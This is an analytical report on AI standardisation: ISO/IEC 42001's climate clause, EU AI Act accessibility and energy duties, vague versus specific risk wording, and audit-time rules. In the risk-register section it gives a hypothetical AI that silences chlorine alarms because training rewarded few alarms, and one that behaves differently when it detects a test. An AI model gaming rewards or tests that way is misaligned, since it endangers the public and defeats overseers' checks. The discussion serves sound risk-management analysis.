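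### Why adding is easier than removing

Several features of ISO's procedure favour accretion, the build-up of requirements in a standard.

The most important factor is scale. With one resolution, the board put the sentence into 31 existing standards, two forthcoming ones, and every management system standard that ISO writes or revises from then on. Removing it one standard at a time would require committees to justify 33 separate deviations. Changing the common text again would presumably take another ballot of all members. If the rules for draft standards applied, opposition from just over a quarter of the votes cast would keep the sentence in.

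The same share of votes could have kept the sentence out in 2023, so the voting rules make it as hard to add as to remove, but people are less likely to try removing it. Supporters of more climate text have a declaration, an action plan and staff who, as ISO told its committees, will "regularly touch base" about progress. Anyone proposing to remove the sentence would have to argue against that whole programme to save each company a few minutes.

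ISO/IEC also don't require a justification showing that a new sentence in the common text is relevant to the subject of each standard it enters. They do require a written justification for a new management system standard. The committee proposing it has to show that there is a market for it, and the JTCG evaluates the justification before countries vote on the proposal.

The sentence also has no expiry date. Committees review their standards periodically, but any revision has to follow the common text as it then stands, so the climate sentence comes back automatically even if it has proved useless. The JTCG keeps committees' deviation reports and looks for trends in them when it revises the common text. It would notice if a dozen committees deleted the sentence, and could then remove it, but this depends on committees going to the trouble of deviating first.

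The episode shows that ISO can quickly add a policy sentence to every management system standard, and could do so again. It does not prove that such additions are accumulating, because climate change is the only policy topic that has its own sentence in clause 4 of the template.

However, common text has considerable benefits. A company that already has a certified security management system can extend it to AI without learning a new vocabulary or setting up a second system of internal audits. The AI committee did not have to invent its own clauses on leadership, documents and corrective action, so it could spend its time on AI. Common text even limits the build-up of requirements in one respect, because ISO advises committees that want extra requirements to look for similar ones in other standards and reuse their wording where possible.

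Exceptions would reduce these benefits. If the AI committee dropped the climate sentence and the security committee kept it, a company certified to both standards would have to follow two versions of clause 4.1. Other committees might then want their own exceptions, and the standards would gradually share less text. Croft could name only one notable management system standard that did not use the common text, the one for medical devices.

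But nearly all of the benefits come from the shared structure, definitions and procedures, not from the climate sentence, so they justify having a common text but not everything ISO puts into it. A relevance test would also have taken little time. If 30 AI experts had spent an hour discussing the sentence, and each certified company needed five minutes to answer it, the discussion would have taken as much time as 360 companies need to answer it once. The experts might well have kept the sentence, given how much electricity AI uses, or they might have written a better one.

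## Accessibility and environmental duties in European AI standards

ISO's management board added the climate sentence to ISO/IEC 42001 without any law requiring it. In the European Union, a cross-cutting requirement can also begin with legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, first pass a law. The Commission then requests standards to support it, and the joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts them.

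At any of these steps, someone can drop a duty, reword it or move it to another document. The EU's AI Act has provisions on both accessibility and energy use, but by late 2026 the standards work was nearly the reverse of what the Act's wording would suggest. JTC 21 had no visible project on accessibility, which the Act makes a binding duty on companies. The Act leaves environmental impact mostly to documentation and voluntary codes, but JTC 21 had produced a report on it, was drafting a standard, and had given it a clause in the draft standard on quality management.

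### The provisions in the Act

Point (l) of the AI Act's *Article 16* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to ensure that the system meets the accessibility requirements of two older directives. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. One directive covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. The other, the European Accessibility Act, covers consumer products and services such as computers and online shops.

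The AI Act's *Recital 80* bases the accessibility duty on the UN convention on the rights of disabled people. The EU and its member states have signed the convention, which obliges them to ensure equal access to information technology. Under the recital, providers should therefore build accessibility into the design of a high-risk system as far as possible.

This duty is plainly cross-cutting, but its scope is less clear. If point (l) only repeats the directives, it requires nothing of a provider whose product falls outside both. The law firm Hogan Lovells argues in *EU AI Act* that point (l) is more than a cross-reference. A broad reading could cover, for example, a screening tool that only a company's own recruiters use.

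The energy provision in Article 40 of the AI Act binds the Commission, not companies. The Commission's request to the standards bodies "shall also ask for deliverables" on reporting and documentation that would improve AI systems' use of resources. The examples are reducing the energy a high-risk system consumes over its life and developing general-purpose models more efficiently. A deliverable can be a technical report, which contains no requirements, so the Commission could comply without creating any new duty for AI companies.

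Two further provisions do not depend on standards. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption. Developers who do not know this figure can base it on the computing resources used. Article 95 provides for voluntary codes of conduct, including codes on assessing and minimising the environmental impact of AI.

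The environmental provisions may not be cross-cutting. Article 1 of the Act, in the copy on ETO AGORA, includes environmental protection among its purposes, so the environment has as good a claim as fundamental rights to be part of the Act's subject. A rule on the energy used in training would also fail the substitution test. This second reason would still apply if one objected that legislators can make any policy relevant by adding it to Article 1.

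### What the Commission requested

The Commission made its first request, M/593, in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. SDIA, a group that works on sustainable digital infrastructure, complains that the Commission acted "in a rush". The early date could explain why the request did not cover energy.

In June 2025, the European Commission replaced M/593 with an amended request, M/613, to reflect the AI Act as passed. But the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) kept the same scope and list of deliverables. These cover ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Accessibility does not have its own area, and environmental protection appears only among the general public interests that the standards should help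 to protect.

The law partly explains why accessibility was left out. Under Article 40, the presumption of compliance for high-risk systems covers the technical requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, and the accessibility duty is in Section 3. But the duty to have a quality management system is also in Section 3, and the Commission requested a standard for that. A more practical reason may be that Europe already had a standard for accessible websites and software, EN 301 549, which other experts maintain. A second set of accessibility rules, written by AI specialists, could easily have been worse.

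The omission of energy is harder to defend, because Article 40 uses "shall". The Bundesnetzagentur writes that one of the Commission's requests covers energy, although the resulting standards have not arrived. However, its description closely follows the wording of Article 40, and the 2025 request has no such item. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the Commission had also not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The most likely explanation is that the Commission has not yet made the energy request.

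The Commission has at least begun preparing for a standard. In 2026, it consulted on how to measure the energy use of AI models and systems, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. It makes sense to settle the measurement method first, but the consultation came more than a year after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

The request also contains two safeguards that ISO's procedure for the climate sentence lacked. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC that the standards must be proportionate and must "primarily focus on the high-risk AI systems' specific hazards and risks". Each standard also needs an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. A committee can still add a clause that goes beyond the law, but a company short of time can see which clauses it needs for legal compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such guide and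 uses "shall" for both the climate sentence and the duty to assess AI risks.

### What JTC 21 produced

| Provision | Force | Result in JTC 21's work |
|---|---|---|
| Article 16(l), accessibility | Binding on providers of high-risk systems | No clause title in the draft of EN 18286; no separate document among the main projects |
| Article 40(2), energy and resources | Binding on the Commission | No item in the request, but a published report and a standard in preparation |
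| Article 53, energy records | Binding on developers of general-purpose models | None; the voluntary code of practice has a form for the figures |
| Article 95(2)(b), environmental impact | Voluntary | None; companies or their associations can write codes |

EN 18286, the quality management standard, is the only harmonised standard for the Act that CEN and CENELEC have finished. Clause 8.6 of the October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is titled "Environmental sustainability". It comes between the clauses on data management and product documentation, and the three share two pages of a document of more than fifty. Companies have to buy the standard to learn whether the final text makes environmental sustainability a duty ("shall") or only advice ("should"), though they may have another way to get it, since in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding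 public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

JTC 21's draft omits ISO's climate sentence, which appears in clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001. The committee borrowed many definitions from ISO's common text but wrote its own clause 4, which is mainly about the laws a provider has to obey. Since it was not writing an ISO standard, it did not have to justify the omission to ISO. The draft shows that a committee can use much of ISO's shared vocabulary without including the shared policy sentence.

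No clause in the draft has accessibility in its title, but clause 4.2 should still lead a provider to it. The clause requires the provider to determine and systematically review the regulatory requirements that its AI systems must meet, which the draft defines to include those of the AI Act. Article 16(l), on accessibility, is one of these. A careless provider could easily miss it, because the note to the clause mentions only the "essential requirements", such as data governance and human oversight, and accessibility is not one of them. An auditor could object if a provider had overlooked accessibility altogether, but clause 4.2 would not help the auditor judge whether a blind person can use the system.

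Environmental impact also has its own documents. CEN/CLC/TR 18145, *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, came out in 2025 as a technical report, so it is not binding. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, a catalogue of the committee's documents, describes a 31-page draft that appears to be the same report. The draft's scope is too specific to have come from inserting "AI" into a template. It includes the environmental impact of developing, deploying and using AI, the use of AI to save energy elsewhere, and "Scope 4" emissions, which are those a technology helps to avoid.

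JTC 21 is drafting a stricter document, prEN 18287, which would contain requirements as well as guidance for evaluating the environmental impact of AI. Because it is a separate standard, it would add nothing to an audit against EN 18286 unless a company, customer or regulator decided to use both.

ISO/IEC Guide 71, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted as their Guide 6, gives standards committees general advice on accessibility for people with different abilities. Like Guide 84 on climate change, it places no duty on AI companies. A committee can follow the guide by considering accessibility and still conclude that another standard already covers it. There is no public record of whether JTC 21 did so.

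EN 18274, published in 2026, sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. None of the ten areas in the Commission's request requires it. Because it concerns the skills of individuals, it adds nothing to the audit of a company's AI system, but the committee did spend some of its time on it.

Supporters of the dilution claim could cite Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. It lists 22 of the committee's main documents as of July 2026. Two are on environmental impact and three on ethics, together 23% of the list. The ethicist standard was finished, while the risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft.

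But the number of documents is a poor measure of effort. A standard on ethicists may have needed only a few specialists who would never have worked on risk management, and it probably provoked fewer arguments. The list also covers fewer than half of the committee's 53 published and unfinished documents. Showing that ethics and the environment slowed the work on risk would require knowing who worked on what and for how long.

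### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the requested standards. They had warned the Commission of significant delays in September 2024.

Sources give different dates for the new deadline. The European Commission's decision of 23 June 2025 gives 31 August 2025. This is odd, because that is only ten weeks after the decision, and CEN and CENELEC had two months just to update their work plan. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat to national governments, gives August 2026. By August 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286 but not the other standards.

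None of the published explanations mentions accessibility, the environment or any other cross-cutting topic as a cause. The Commission's decision describes the subject as technically complex and novel. The secretariat agreed, adding that consensus among many interests takes time and that many of the experts were new to writing standards. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, wrote in 2024 that participants had struggled to agree on which new projects to start and how much each should cover.

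Disputes about scope could include arguments over whether to add an environmental clause, but the JRC does not mention any such arguments. The law firm CMS, in *Speed vs Safety* (2025), reported that consensus was particularly difficult to reach on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Deciding how to measure and correct a model's bias is a question about AI, and the datasets and bias standards respond to the Commission's request, though someone who regards fairness as an outside policy might count bias as cross-cutting.

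Official bodies might prefer not to blame cross-cutting work publicly for the delay, so their silence is weak evidence that it wasn't the cause. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group with less reason to be tactful, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being written. According to the European Commission's summary of the complaint, the group objected to secrecy and the dominance of a few large companies, not to an excess of policy topics. Supporters of the dilution claim would therefore need new evidence that cross-cutting work caused the delay.

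*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures that the two organizations' technical boards took in October 2025 to speed up the work. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Each draft would still go through a public consultation called the Enquiry. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish the standard, leaving the comments for the next version.

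According to CMS, several committee members warned that the plan could undermine consensus. The plan also makes it harder to correct mistakes about which clauses belong in a standard. Suppose a disability organisation notices during the Enquiry that a draft has no accessibility clause, while an engineer thinks its environmental clause should be removed. If the draft passes, both will have to wait for the next version.

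The measures suggest that the boards could set priorities when time was short. CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts focus on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, all part of the requested work. If environmental documents were competing for the same experts, the boards could presumably have reassigned those experts too.

### The position in late 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (*Regulation 2026/1744*), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. In the recitals, legislators cited the late standards and the late creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements as reasons.

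The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The accessibility duty is in Article 16, so the new dates apply to it too, but the two older directives continue to apply to whatever they already covered.

EN 18286 has been a harmonised standard with full legal effect since its citation in October. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Ingenieros.es, a Spanish engineering site, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. Some pages that suggest otherwise appear to be older. CEN's entry in one catalogue is still labelled "Not Harmonized", and CEN-CENELEC said in a notice after the June approval that the citation should follow later in the year.

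The other requested standards were still in development in October, according to European Parliament Research. Unless CEN and CENELEC removed clause 8.6 from the final text, Europe had a harmonised AI standard with a clause on environmental sustainability before it had a harmonised standard on risk management. Quality management was the first of the ten areas to be ready, and a clause of about a page is unlikely to have delayed the others, even if the order looks bad.

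Outsiders cannot easily find out why the environment got a clause and accessibility did not. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department responsible did not directly receive the minutes of the working group the Observatory had asked about, and held no documents showing which organisations the experts came from. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

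### The case for the duties

The accessibility duty has much stronger democratic backing than ISO's climate sentence. An elected parliament and national governments adopted it, gave their reasons in public, and can repeal it. They reopened the Act in 2026 and left the duty in place. Legislators were entitled to decide that companies must attend to both accessibility and more serious dangers, even if an auditor thinks the first distracts from the second.

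This argument covers only what the legislators chose. They decided that the Commission should request documents on energy use, but they did not vote for clause 8.6 or for a standard on ethicists. Providers will have to comply with Article 16(l) whether or not EN 18286 mentions it, so the case for a clause has to be that companies would otherwise overlook the duty. That is plausible, since Hogan Lovells observe that accessibility has received far less attention than the Act's other requirements.

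Both sets of provisions also address harm to people outside the company. The Bundesnetzagentur cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their demand will double by 2030. Companies pay for their electricity, but other people bear much of the harm from the emissions. Energy records could also help with safety, because developers can estimate energy use from computing resources, and the Act uses training computation to help identify the most capable models.

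For disabled people, the harm is more direct. An employer buys a hiring tool, but the applicants have to use it. A blind applicant who cannot submit the form loses the chance of a job, and the employer may never find out, because its records contain only the people who succeeded in applying. Commercial pressure is therefore unlikely to fix the fault.

Accessibility can also make a system safer. Hogan Lovells describe inaccessibility as a potential safety risk. It could weaken human oversight, for example, if an AI system warns its operator of a malfunction by changing a green light to red. A colour-blind operator could miss the warning, and an auditor checking the interface for accessibility might be the first person to notice the problem.

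## Generic risk language and what it fails to ask

Generic risk language is wording so broad that any organisation could comply with it without addressing a particular threat. The risk clauses in an AI standard can bind every certified company without mentioning a specific danger, whereas a clause on climate change or accessibility names its subject. This is relevant to the last premise of the dilution claim, that there was scrutiny of serious failures in the first place.

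### Risk as the "effect of uncertainty"

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty" and an effect as any deviation from the expected, good or bad. Both a model being better at Portuguese than its developer expected and a model unexpectedly helping someone make a weapon count as effects. The definition comes from ISO's common text and isn't specific to AI, so it could apply equally to a cocoa grower. It is not a cross-cutting requirement, because it serves no separate policy aim.

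The standard is explicit about how much this leaves to the company. A note to clause 6.1.1, in the identical edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes the definition as allowing "a broad vision of risk adaptable to any sector". Each organisation has to adopt a vision that suits its context, and may use a narrower definition from its own industry or the safety definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

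The company also decides which risks to assess. Under clause 6.1.2, it identifies the risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, which it sets itself. It must assess the consequences only of the risks it has identified, so a danger that nobody at the company thought of is not analysed.

The same gap can affect the choice of controls. ISO/IEC accept, as a reason for leaving out an Annex A control, that the risk assessment did not show a need for it. An organization whose assessment missed a danger can therefore use that assessment to justify leaving out the control that might have caught it.

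For the risks it lists, the company must carry out its treatment plan, check that the treatments work and revise those that don't. It must also repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when something significant changes.

### Harm to people in the European draft

JTC 21's risk management standard for the AI Act, prEN 18228, starts from harm instead. In the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), risk consists of the probability and severity of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts if it can affect people in one of those ways. Risks to the company itself, such as a fall in its share price, are outside the draft's scope, though a company could properly list them under ISO/IEC 42001.

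A mass-casualty failure is plainly a severe harm to health, but an alignment-relevant failure is harder to classify. A model that games its evaluation has not yet hurt anyone, so the provider would have to work out how that behaviour could lead to harm. No clause title in the draft mentions the problem, although a non-binding annex gives examples of hazards.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, JTC 21's draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk, though it requires providers to set objective criteria for them. The draft's sentence on this matches one in ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard for that industry, except that ISO wrote "manufacturers" instead of "providers". A single level would make little sense for medical devices, since patients accept risks from an artificial heart valve that nobody would accept from a sticking plaster. The same applies to AI systems, which vary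 just as widely.

Setting an acceptable level of risk is also a value judgement. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Reasonableness and other principles for deciding how much risk management is enough* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) calls this criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and contrasts it with the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. A technical committee has little authority to decide how many injuries a better product is worth, but the draft leaves that decision to the company that profits from the release.

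CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU* also bans requirements that nobody can verify, and this ban may encourage generic wording too. An auditor can verify that a company has written criteria, but not that it has met a duty to be "sufficiently safe". Generic wording is not inevitable, though, because an auditor can also verify a numerical limit.

The draft's definition of "state of the art" could make it weaker against newer dangers. Providers have to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which, according to a note, does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. A provider could therefore argue that it does not have to use new methods for detecting whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

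The draft's wording may still change. Germany's public consultation on it ended on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, passed months after ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that it had failed its first vote and drawn 1,288 comments.

### One line in a risk register

Suppose a developer sells an AI system that controls chlorine dosing at a water-treatment plant. The developer's risk register, a list of risks and the developer's response to each, includes the entry "model may behave unexpectedly; mitigated by testing".

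The first half of this line nearly paraphrases the definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001, since unexpected behaviour is a deviation from the expected. An auditor could hardly deny that the developer has identified a risk, but would struggle to say what that risk is. The table compares what the line could satisfy under the two texts, based on the clause titles and definitions in the European draft.

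| Part of the entry | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| "Model may behave unexpectedly" | Could count as an identified risk (6.1.2) | Perhaps a characteristic related to risk (6.2.3), but not a hazard or a harm (6.2.4) |
| No likelihood or severity | Incomplete, though "low" and "moderate" might do (6.1.2) | Nothing specific enough to estimate (6.3) |
| "Mitigated by testing" | Could count as a treatment (6.1.3) and point to the control on verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Too little for a test plan (8.2); risk control is a separate clause (9) |
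| No acceptable limit | The developer sets its own criteria elsewhere (6.1.1) | The developer sets its own objective criteria elsewhere (4.4) |

An auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001 could still object. The developer has to determine risks according to the system's domain and intended use, and the entry has nothing to do with water. The assessment process must also give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the developer repeats it. The auditor could ask two engineers separately how serious the entry is. If one is thinking of a garbled report and the other of an outbreak of disease, the process isn't giving consistent results. The auditor could also ask how testing reduces the risk, since a test only finds a fault and somebody still has to fix it.

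The developer can answer these objections with little effort. It adds "during chlorine dosing" to the line, rates the likelihood as low and the severity as moderate on a scale with written definitions, and attaches a test report with a promise to fix any faults. The auditor may then have no nonconformity to record, even if nobody has considered whether the system might learn to hide an alarm.

The line would be much harder to defend under the European draft. It names no harm, so the developer would have no probability or severity to estimate. CEN-CENELEC also define a test plan as a detailed description of the test objectives, the means of achieving them and the schedule, and the single word "testing" provides none of these. But the auditor would still have no official limit to hold the developer to.

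A specific entry might read:

> The system may silence low-chlorine alarms instead of raising the dose, because its training rewarded having few alarms. At the plant, this failure could send under-treated water to 40,000 homes and make people ill. Before each release, engineers simulate 500 dosing faults, and they stop the release if the system silences even one alarm.

This invented entry has a named behaviour, a test, a threshold and a consequence. The failure is also relevant to alignment, because the developer wanted safe water and the system tries to keep alarms quiet. An assessor could write much of the entry by following the European Commission's general method for assessing product risks, which involves defining the product, identifying the hazard and the people at risk, and describing how the hazard could harm them.

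The developer may have got all of this wrong, but an auditor can now find that out. The auditor can ask for the 500 results and work out how much they show. Even with no failures in 500 independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%. (This is the 95% confidence limit, the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup> = 0.05.) At that rate, a plant with 100 dosing faults a year would have a silenced alarm about every 20 months on average. The auditor could fairly ask whether the developer's own criteria allow that. If the system can tell a simulation from the real plant, the 500 runs may be very weak evidence of how it would behave in the plant.

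Some risks do not suit a numerical threshold. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, lists other kinds of verification for risks to fundamental rights, such as consulting the people affected and having independent experts review the system. An entry can therefore be specific without a number if it records whom the developer will consult and what kind of objection would stop the release.

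### Evidence from company reports

Accounting researchers have compared vague and specific risk wording for years. Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to describe their most significant risks in their annual reports. It tells them to avoid generic statements that could apply to any firm.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific these descriptions were. They counted the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the length of the risk section. Their sample covered 14,865 company-years from 2006 to 2011. They also measured how far each share price moved, in either direction, in the three days around when the report was filed.

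More specific reports were associated with larger price movements, after controlling for factors such as company size and report length. The effect was small: an increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, compared with an average movement of 4%. It does not seem to come from a lasting feature of the companies, because their 2006 specificity scores did not predict price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required these sections.

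Hope and colleagues also examined 627 valuations by Morgan Stanley analysts, who give a best case and a worst case as well as a central forecast. A wide gap between the two cases should mean that the central forecast is more likely to be far from the actual result. This held for companies with very specific risk sections, but not for those with very vague ones. The analysts seemed to judge risk better when they had more specific text, though the sample is small and from one bank.

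*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch, Spanakis and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 30,000 US filings from more than 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the statements were generic or gave little detail on mitigation.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 British annual reports. A passage was "boilerplate" if it could appear unchanged in any report, "moderate" if it identified an area of risk but no mechanism or mitigation, and "substantive" if it described both a mechanism and concrete measures. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI risk, but only 4.3% were rated substantive. Most of the rest were moderate, and only about 11% of the reports that mentioned AI risk were boilerplate.

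The share of reports with any substantive passage is probably higher than 4.3%, because each report got the rating that most of its passages had. The ratings are also approximate, and one person produced the labels used to check the model's classifications.

A disclosure can be specific without describing the danger. Jaworski and Sutton give one example of a substantive passage in which a company states that it allocated £5 million to make three high-risk systems comply with the AI Act by a certain date. The passage includes an amount and a deadline but doesn't describe what the systems might do wrong. The American measure has the same weakness because it counts any company name or date as specific.

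### From investors to auditors

Investors have to rely largely on what a company publishes. An auditor who finds a vague line in a register can ask for the test results and question the engineers, so vagueness should matter less. But investors have their own money at stake, while a certification body works for the company it audits. The investor studies are evidence that specific wording contains more useful information, but not that an auditor would act on it.

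Judges and SEC staff are a closer comparison, because they check a text against a rule. American companies that publish forecasts get some protection from lawsuits if they include meaningful warnings about risk. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on such warnings. Official guidance favours specific warnings, but the judges were less likely to reject vague ones. The probability of an "inadequate" ruling was 13.7% lower at the third quartile of vagueness than at the first.

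Across 33,725 company-years, SEC staff were slightly less likely to query risk sections that used the same phrases as others in their industry. Going from the first to the third quartile of standard phrasing lowered the probability of a query by about 0.5%. Vagueness made no clear difference after accounting for standard phrasing.

These are correlations, and the vaguer warnings may have been better in some way the researchers did not measure. But a plausible reason for the judges' pattern is that broad warnings leave out fewer risks. When judges rejected a warning, their most common reason was that the company had left out an important risk.

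If certification auditors behave like these judges, a developer has good reason to write "may behave unexpectedly", because that phrase covers almost any accident. But an auditor has to decide whether the company is managing the risk, while a judge decides whether investors received a fair warning. Nobody appears to have tested how auditors respond by giving them the same AI system with either a vague or a specific risk register and comparing their findings.

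### The case for broad wording

A committee that wrote a closed list of dangers would have to predict what AI systems will do years later. Under a broad duty, a company cannot dismiss a newly discovered danger just because the standard does not name it. Broad wording also suits organisations of every size. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would make no sense for a small firm whose AI sorts invoices.

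Some evidence suggests that broad duties can produce relevant answers. The SEC requires companies to disclose their most significant risks but lets them decide which those are. Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2014), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and that companies gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. However, companies have long experience of risks such as debt and tax, and investors can sue over an omission.

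Companies that are free to choose which AI risks to report may not choose the worst ones. In the British reports for 2025, the most common AI risks were competition (27.4% of reports), cybersecurity (25.7%) and operational or technical problems (24.2%). None of Jaworski and Sutton's ten categories is specifically about mass casualties or loss of human control. When they let the language model choose its own labels for a sample of 96 passages, no theme fell outside the ten. Few of these companies develop advanced models, so most had no particular reason to discuss such dangers. But the pattern fits the suspicion that broad wording allows companies to address catastrophic dangers but doesn't make them likely to.

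The defence is weakest for dangers nobody foresaw. A broad clause helps only after someone at the company has thought of the danger. Until then, an auditor working from the phrase "effect of uncertainty" has nothing specific to look for.

A committee can also leave the list of dangers open without accepting vague entries. It could require each entry to include a behaviour, its consequence, a test or other check, and a result that would make the company act. This requirement would also apply to dangers that researchers discover later, and an auditor could verify that the company had met it. The AI committee could add it to ISO/IEC 42001 without changing the common text.

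Small firms could cope with this if they had fewer risks to record. A two-person company that resells a chatbot could cite the developer's tests and write down what it would do if customers reported dangerous answers. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 similarly allows for the provider's size while keeping the level of protection that the law requires. Choosing a sensible threshold still takes expertise, and some firms would copy one from a template, which would make their records look more rigorous than they were.

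Companies also have reasons to stay vague. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spend heavily on research write less specific risk sections, which is consistent with a fear of helping competitors. Companies should have less of this fear with an auditor, who does not publish the register. But a developer might worry that a court would later obtain the register and find a precise description of a danger the developer had failed to fix.

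Specific entries can also narrow people's attention. Engineers watching for silenced alarms may overlook other failures, so a general duty to look for new dangers would still be useful. Loose wording is also better where nobody can give a meaningful probability, as with lasting loss of human control. The European draft makes probability part of the definition of risk, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires an estimate of likelihood only "where applicable". For dangers like loss of control, a developer could base its threshold on what the model can do, as frontier safety frameworks do, rather than on how often it has failed.

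## Auditors' time and attention

Even a specific risk register has to be read by someone. An auditor has a limited attention budget to divide among the requirements of a standard. This budget consists of time, expertise, and what the auditor thinks to look for, and more of one does not necessarily make up for a lack of another. An auditor who has a spare afternoon but knows little about machine learning is unlikely to notice that a model games its evaluations. A machine learning expert who has come to check that forms have the correct signatures may also miss it.

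The second premise of the dilution claim is that auditors' time and attention do not grow when a standard gains requirements. This is fairly easy to check for time, because ISO and IEC have published rules on how long an AI audit must take.

### From headcount to auditor days

The rules on audit time are in ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 supplement for certification bodies. Annex A, which covers audit time, is binding, while Annex B contains only examples (ISO/IEC, 2025). The figures below come from the draft of JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, a Japanese edition with the same technical content. JSA published the final edition in August 2026.

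The certification body first counts the people who work on the AI life cycle under the organisation's control, including contractors and staff on all shifts. It counts part-time staff in proportion to their hours. It then looks up the organisation's role. A producer develops AI systems, a provider supplies products or services that use them, and a user only uses them.

| People working on AI | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
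|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6.0 days | 11.5 days |
| 86–125 | 12.0 days | 8.0 days | 16.0 days |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 days | 12.5 days | 24.5 days |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28.0 days | 18.5 days | 37.5 days |

An auditor day is eight hours of one person's work, so two auditors complete five auditor days in two and a half days. The time allotted to an audit includes planning and writing the report but not travel. Normally, at least 70% of it should go to the audit itself, whether on site or remote. For a producer with ten people, the total is five auditor days, or 40 hours, and the 70% minimum is 28 hours.

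These figures are for the first audit. Each year's surveillance should take about a third as long, and the recertification audit in the third year should take at least two-thirds as long as a new first audit would.

Audit time rises much more slowly than headcount. A producer with 10,700 people gets 5.6 times as many audit days as one with ten. This is reasonable because both have to meet the same clauses. But headcount is a poor guide to danger, since a team of ten adapting a powerful model for use in a hospital may pose more risk than a team of a hundred working on invoice sorting.

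The headcount can also be wrong. The certification firm Sensiba publishes part of the same table in English and advises clients to include third-party vendors in their headcount, but a note in the standard excludes external service providers. If a producer has 25 staff of its own and five engineers at a vendor, the audit takes 7 days without the vendor's engineers and 8.5 days with them. The difference is 12 hours, far more than any auditor would spend on a question about climate change.

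The producer column has the same figures as the table for information security audits in the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006, so the figures are eight years older than the climate sentence. The AI committee also drew on security audits for the 70% rule, according to a note to the rule. It is therefore unlikely that anyone calculated these numbers from the time it takes to check each requirement of ISO/IEC 42001.

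### What brings extra time

The certification body must adjust the figure in the table for five features of the client:

- the number of regulatory frameworks that apply to it
- the number of AI systems
- the number of those systems with high-risk or sensitive purposes
- the number of contracts with third parties
- the number of controls in its statement of applicability

Annex B illustrates two ways to do this. In Option A, the certification body adds days, for example one day for each regulatory framework after the first, and a tenth of a day for each control that the client has added to the 38 in ISO/IEC 42001, up to a limit of two days. In Option B, it scores the client's business and AI systems, then adjusts the total by between −30% and +100%. Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, requires certification bodies to choose between the options according to risk (*Circolare tecnica DC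 N° 08/2026*, 2026).

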